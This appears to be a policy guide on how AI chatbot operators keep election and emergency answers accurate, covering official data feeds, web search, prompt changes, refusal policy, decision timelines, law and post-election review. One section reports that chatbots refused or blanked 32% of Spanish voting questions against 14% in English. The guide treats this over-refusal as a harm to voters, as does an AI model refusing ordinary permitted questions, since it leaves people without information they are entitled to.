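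The argument for a feed is that its information comes from the offices that set the rules. In States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), Luis Lozada, who runs Democracy Works, points out that a chatbot reading the open web may find information that has been altered or taken out of context. The Post nevertheless found significant errors in voter guides from both ChatGPT and Claude. These errors don't show that the feeds failed, since both companies introduced them only weeks before the vote, and a feed of deadlines and polling places can't supply a list of the candidates on a ballot. But they do show that an operator has to check, months ahead, which questions a feed covers before counting them as solved.

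#### Web search

Before the midterms, Anthropic tested whether Claude would search the web when asked about candidates, voting procedures, dates and key races. It wrote over 200 questions, with three variations of each. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Anthropic concludes that users asking about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information.

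The test measured whether a search took place, not whether the answer was right. De la Fuente and colleagues also switched on web search, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 64% of their English questions accurately and completely. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap between the search rate and the accuracy rate is wide enough to show that searching solves only part of the problem. The missed searches also matter during a surge. If a model didn't search for the remaining 5% to 8% of 10,000 voting questions on Election Day, it would answer 500 to 800 of them from memory.

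Search can also introduce errors. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, repeating a mistake from a small, largely AI-written website it cited. The site's owner, who told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop," corrected the page. Restricting election searches to official sites and a few trusted ones would prevent many such errors. But it would also exclude the local newspaper that first reports a flooded polling place, so the operator needs a way to add sources during the day.

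#### Instructions and restricted outputs

If a court extends voting hours in one county, the operator can add a sentence to the system prompt that gives the county, the new closing time and the official source. This needs no retraining. But the sentence goes into every conversation, so the model may apply it to a neighboring county or bring up the ruling when nobody has asked. Adding it only to conversations about voting in that state reduces the risk.

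Restricting a format is a more intrusive measure because it changes what users can make. For the midterms, OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with cartoon-style illustrations when users requested images of election interference or images that might discourage voting. A photorealistic picture of a very long line outside a polling place could keep people at home, but a drawing is harder to mistake for evidence and still lets satirists make their point. The measure doesn't affect images from other companies' tools, and a cartoon's caption can still give a false closing time for the polls.

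### Whether to refuse election questions

In 2024, Google limited Gemini's answers about elections in India, the US, the UK and the EU, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. That policy has since loosened. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in June that Gemini and AI Mode responded to election questions, although a quick check found that ordinary Google search still left out AI content.

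The case for refusing to answer is that voters can't undo a missed deadline and can find the answer on official election sites. A company that knows its product is wrong one time in ten has little excuse for giving out polling hours. Refusal is also the only measure that works immediately against an error nobody yet understands. Amazon paused its voter guides after the Post contacted it about Alexa's mistakes.

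However, some people who get no answer will stop looking. Suppose answering misleads six voters in a hundred, and everyone who keeps looking after a refusal finds the right information. If missing information were as harmful as wrong information, refusing would do more harm than answering if more than six in a hundred stopped looking. The true break-even point is somewhat higher, because people who got no answer know that they don't have one. But some of those who look elsewhere will find a rumor instead of an election office, which lowers the break-even point.

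Refusals may also affect some voters more than others. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Even a blanket rule applied equally to both languages would do more harm to voters with fewer official pages in their language. OpenAI and Anthropic have another reason to avoid refusals, because both mark a model down in their political bias tests for declining to discuss some political topics. Bernard doubts that a refusal is a sign of bias. If this scoring makes a model less likely to decline when it lacks the correct deadline, it reduces accuracy.

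A narrow refusal with a link is usually better than refusing everything or refusing nothing. Chatbots already do this for polling places, which they can't look up without an address. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers to the polling place question but in only 33.6% of its answers to the other questions. An operator could extend this to any fact that its monitor shows the model can't state reliably, such as the congressional district for an address, while the model goes on explaining how to register. The operator should reserve blanket refusals for the hours when it knows that answers are dangerously wrong but doesn't know why.

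### Disasters and people in distress

The lightest response, such as a link, isn't always the safest in a disaster. Someone driving away from a fire with a weak signal has little use for a link, and an answer from an hour ago may be wrong. When a user asks whether a tsunami warning is still in force, the model should read the warning center's live feed and give the time of the latest notice. If it can't reach the feed, it should say so and tell the user to treat the warning as active. Staying on high ground an hour too long is much less dangerous than returning to the beach too early, so Grok's false report that the Hawaii warning had been cancelled was the more dangerous kind of error.

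OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT refers people at risk of suicide to the 988 line in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory elsewhere. A disaster can overload a helpline or cut the phone network, so an operator that expects more distressed users should warn the helplines and ask which alternatives are working. It should also test the referral in each language. Having the model refuse to talk would be a poor safeguard, because the person may not try anyone else. The answer monitor should check whether the model gave a working number and whether the rest of its reply was safe.

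### Who decides, and how quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up election war rooms for the first time in 2026 (陈, 2026, *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*). OpenAI planned to run its war room, the Election Operations Center, until officials had counted all the votes. Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said the center brought teams together to respond quickly to emerging issues and enforce policies (WPXI, 2026, *Election 2026*).

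Putting people in one room helps only if they know in advance who may change what. The lighter a response is, the more junior the person who can approve it. An operator might set these limits, counted from the moment an analyst confirms that answers are wrong:

| Within | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Add an official link | The analyst on duty |
| 1 hour | Change instructions, sources or search | The product lead, after a quick test |
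| 2 hours | Refuse one kind of question | A senior manager |

The team also needs someone who can reach election offices or emergency managers by phone to verify corrections, because a correction based on a rumor is worse than no correction.

An example shows how much the deadlines matter. Suppose a ruling at 10 a.m. makes 40% of answers to a question wrong, 600 people an hour ask it, and polls close at 8 p.m. Without a response, 240 people an hour get the wrong answer. A link added after 15 minutes keeps half of the people who get a wrong answer from being misled, and new instructions after an hour cut the error rate to 2%. About 204 people are misled by the time polls close. If the team adds no link and takes three hours to agree on the instructions, the total rises to 804, and most of the increase comes from the two extra hours.

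#### Undoing a change

Changes made in haste are more likely to contain mistakes, so every change needs a saved earlier version and an expiry time. For example, instructions about extended voting hours should expire when the polls close, or the model will keep telling people they can still vote. Whoever is on duty should be able to restore the earlier version without asking permission.

Before a change goes live, the team should test it on questions it should affect and on questions it should not. Anthropic's election policy test has a similar structure, with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would fail half of it. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one failure. Such a test is a good way to check whether a hurried new rule against election misinformation also blocks a teacher's lesson on voting.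 It is less useful for judging how a model handles determined opponents. In longer simulated conversations modeled on influence campaigns, the two models responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to imposing a legal duty to prepare for elections. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these must assess and reduce serious risks to elections. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that these services base AI-generated answers about voting on official sources where possible, warn users of errors and review their measures after the vote. The guidelines aren't binding, but a service that departs from them may have to show that its own measures work equally well. In a serious crisis, the Commission can also require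 these services to act, though none of these duties apply to a chatbot that isn't part of a designated service.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to influence how people vote, which doesn't describe a general chatbot answering a question about polling hours.

No US federal law sets an accuracy standard for chatbots' answers about voting. OpenAI supports two Senate bills on AI and elections. One would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither seems to place any burden on the AI companies. Federal emergency alert rules apply to broadcasters, cable systems and mobile carriers, not to chatbots. The clearest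 duties are in California and New York, which require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Whether a general assistant counts as a companion depends on each law's definition and on how the product behaves.

### The review after the event

Anthropic published its review of the midterms on December 3, a month after the vote. It reports that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. Those referrals are worth measuring, but they don't establish that the answers given with the links were correct, and the October tests give good reason to check. A useful public review would report the number of voting questions and the error rate for each week, state and language, before and after each safeguard went live.

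The internal review should start with a timeline of each problem, showing when the facts changed and when the first wrong answer, the alarm, the decision and the correction occurred. Multiplying the number of wrong answers per hour by the length of each interval shows where the harm built up. If four of a problem's five hours passed before anyone noticed, a faster approval process would have saved little time. The team should also count the changes it had to undo and the alerts that led to no action.

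Finding out who discovered each error can reveal gaps in a company's own checks. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them, which suggests that reporters had found failures the companies had missed or not yet fixed. Developers should add every question that exposed such a failure to the permanent test list, with the official answer as of that date. They can then run the list on each new model well before the next election, leaving time to fix any failures.
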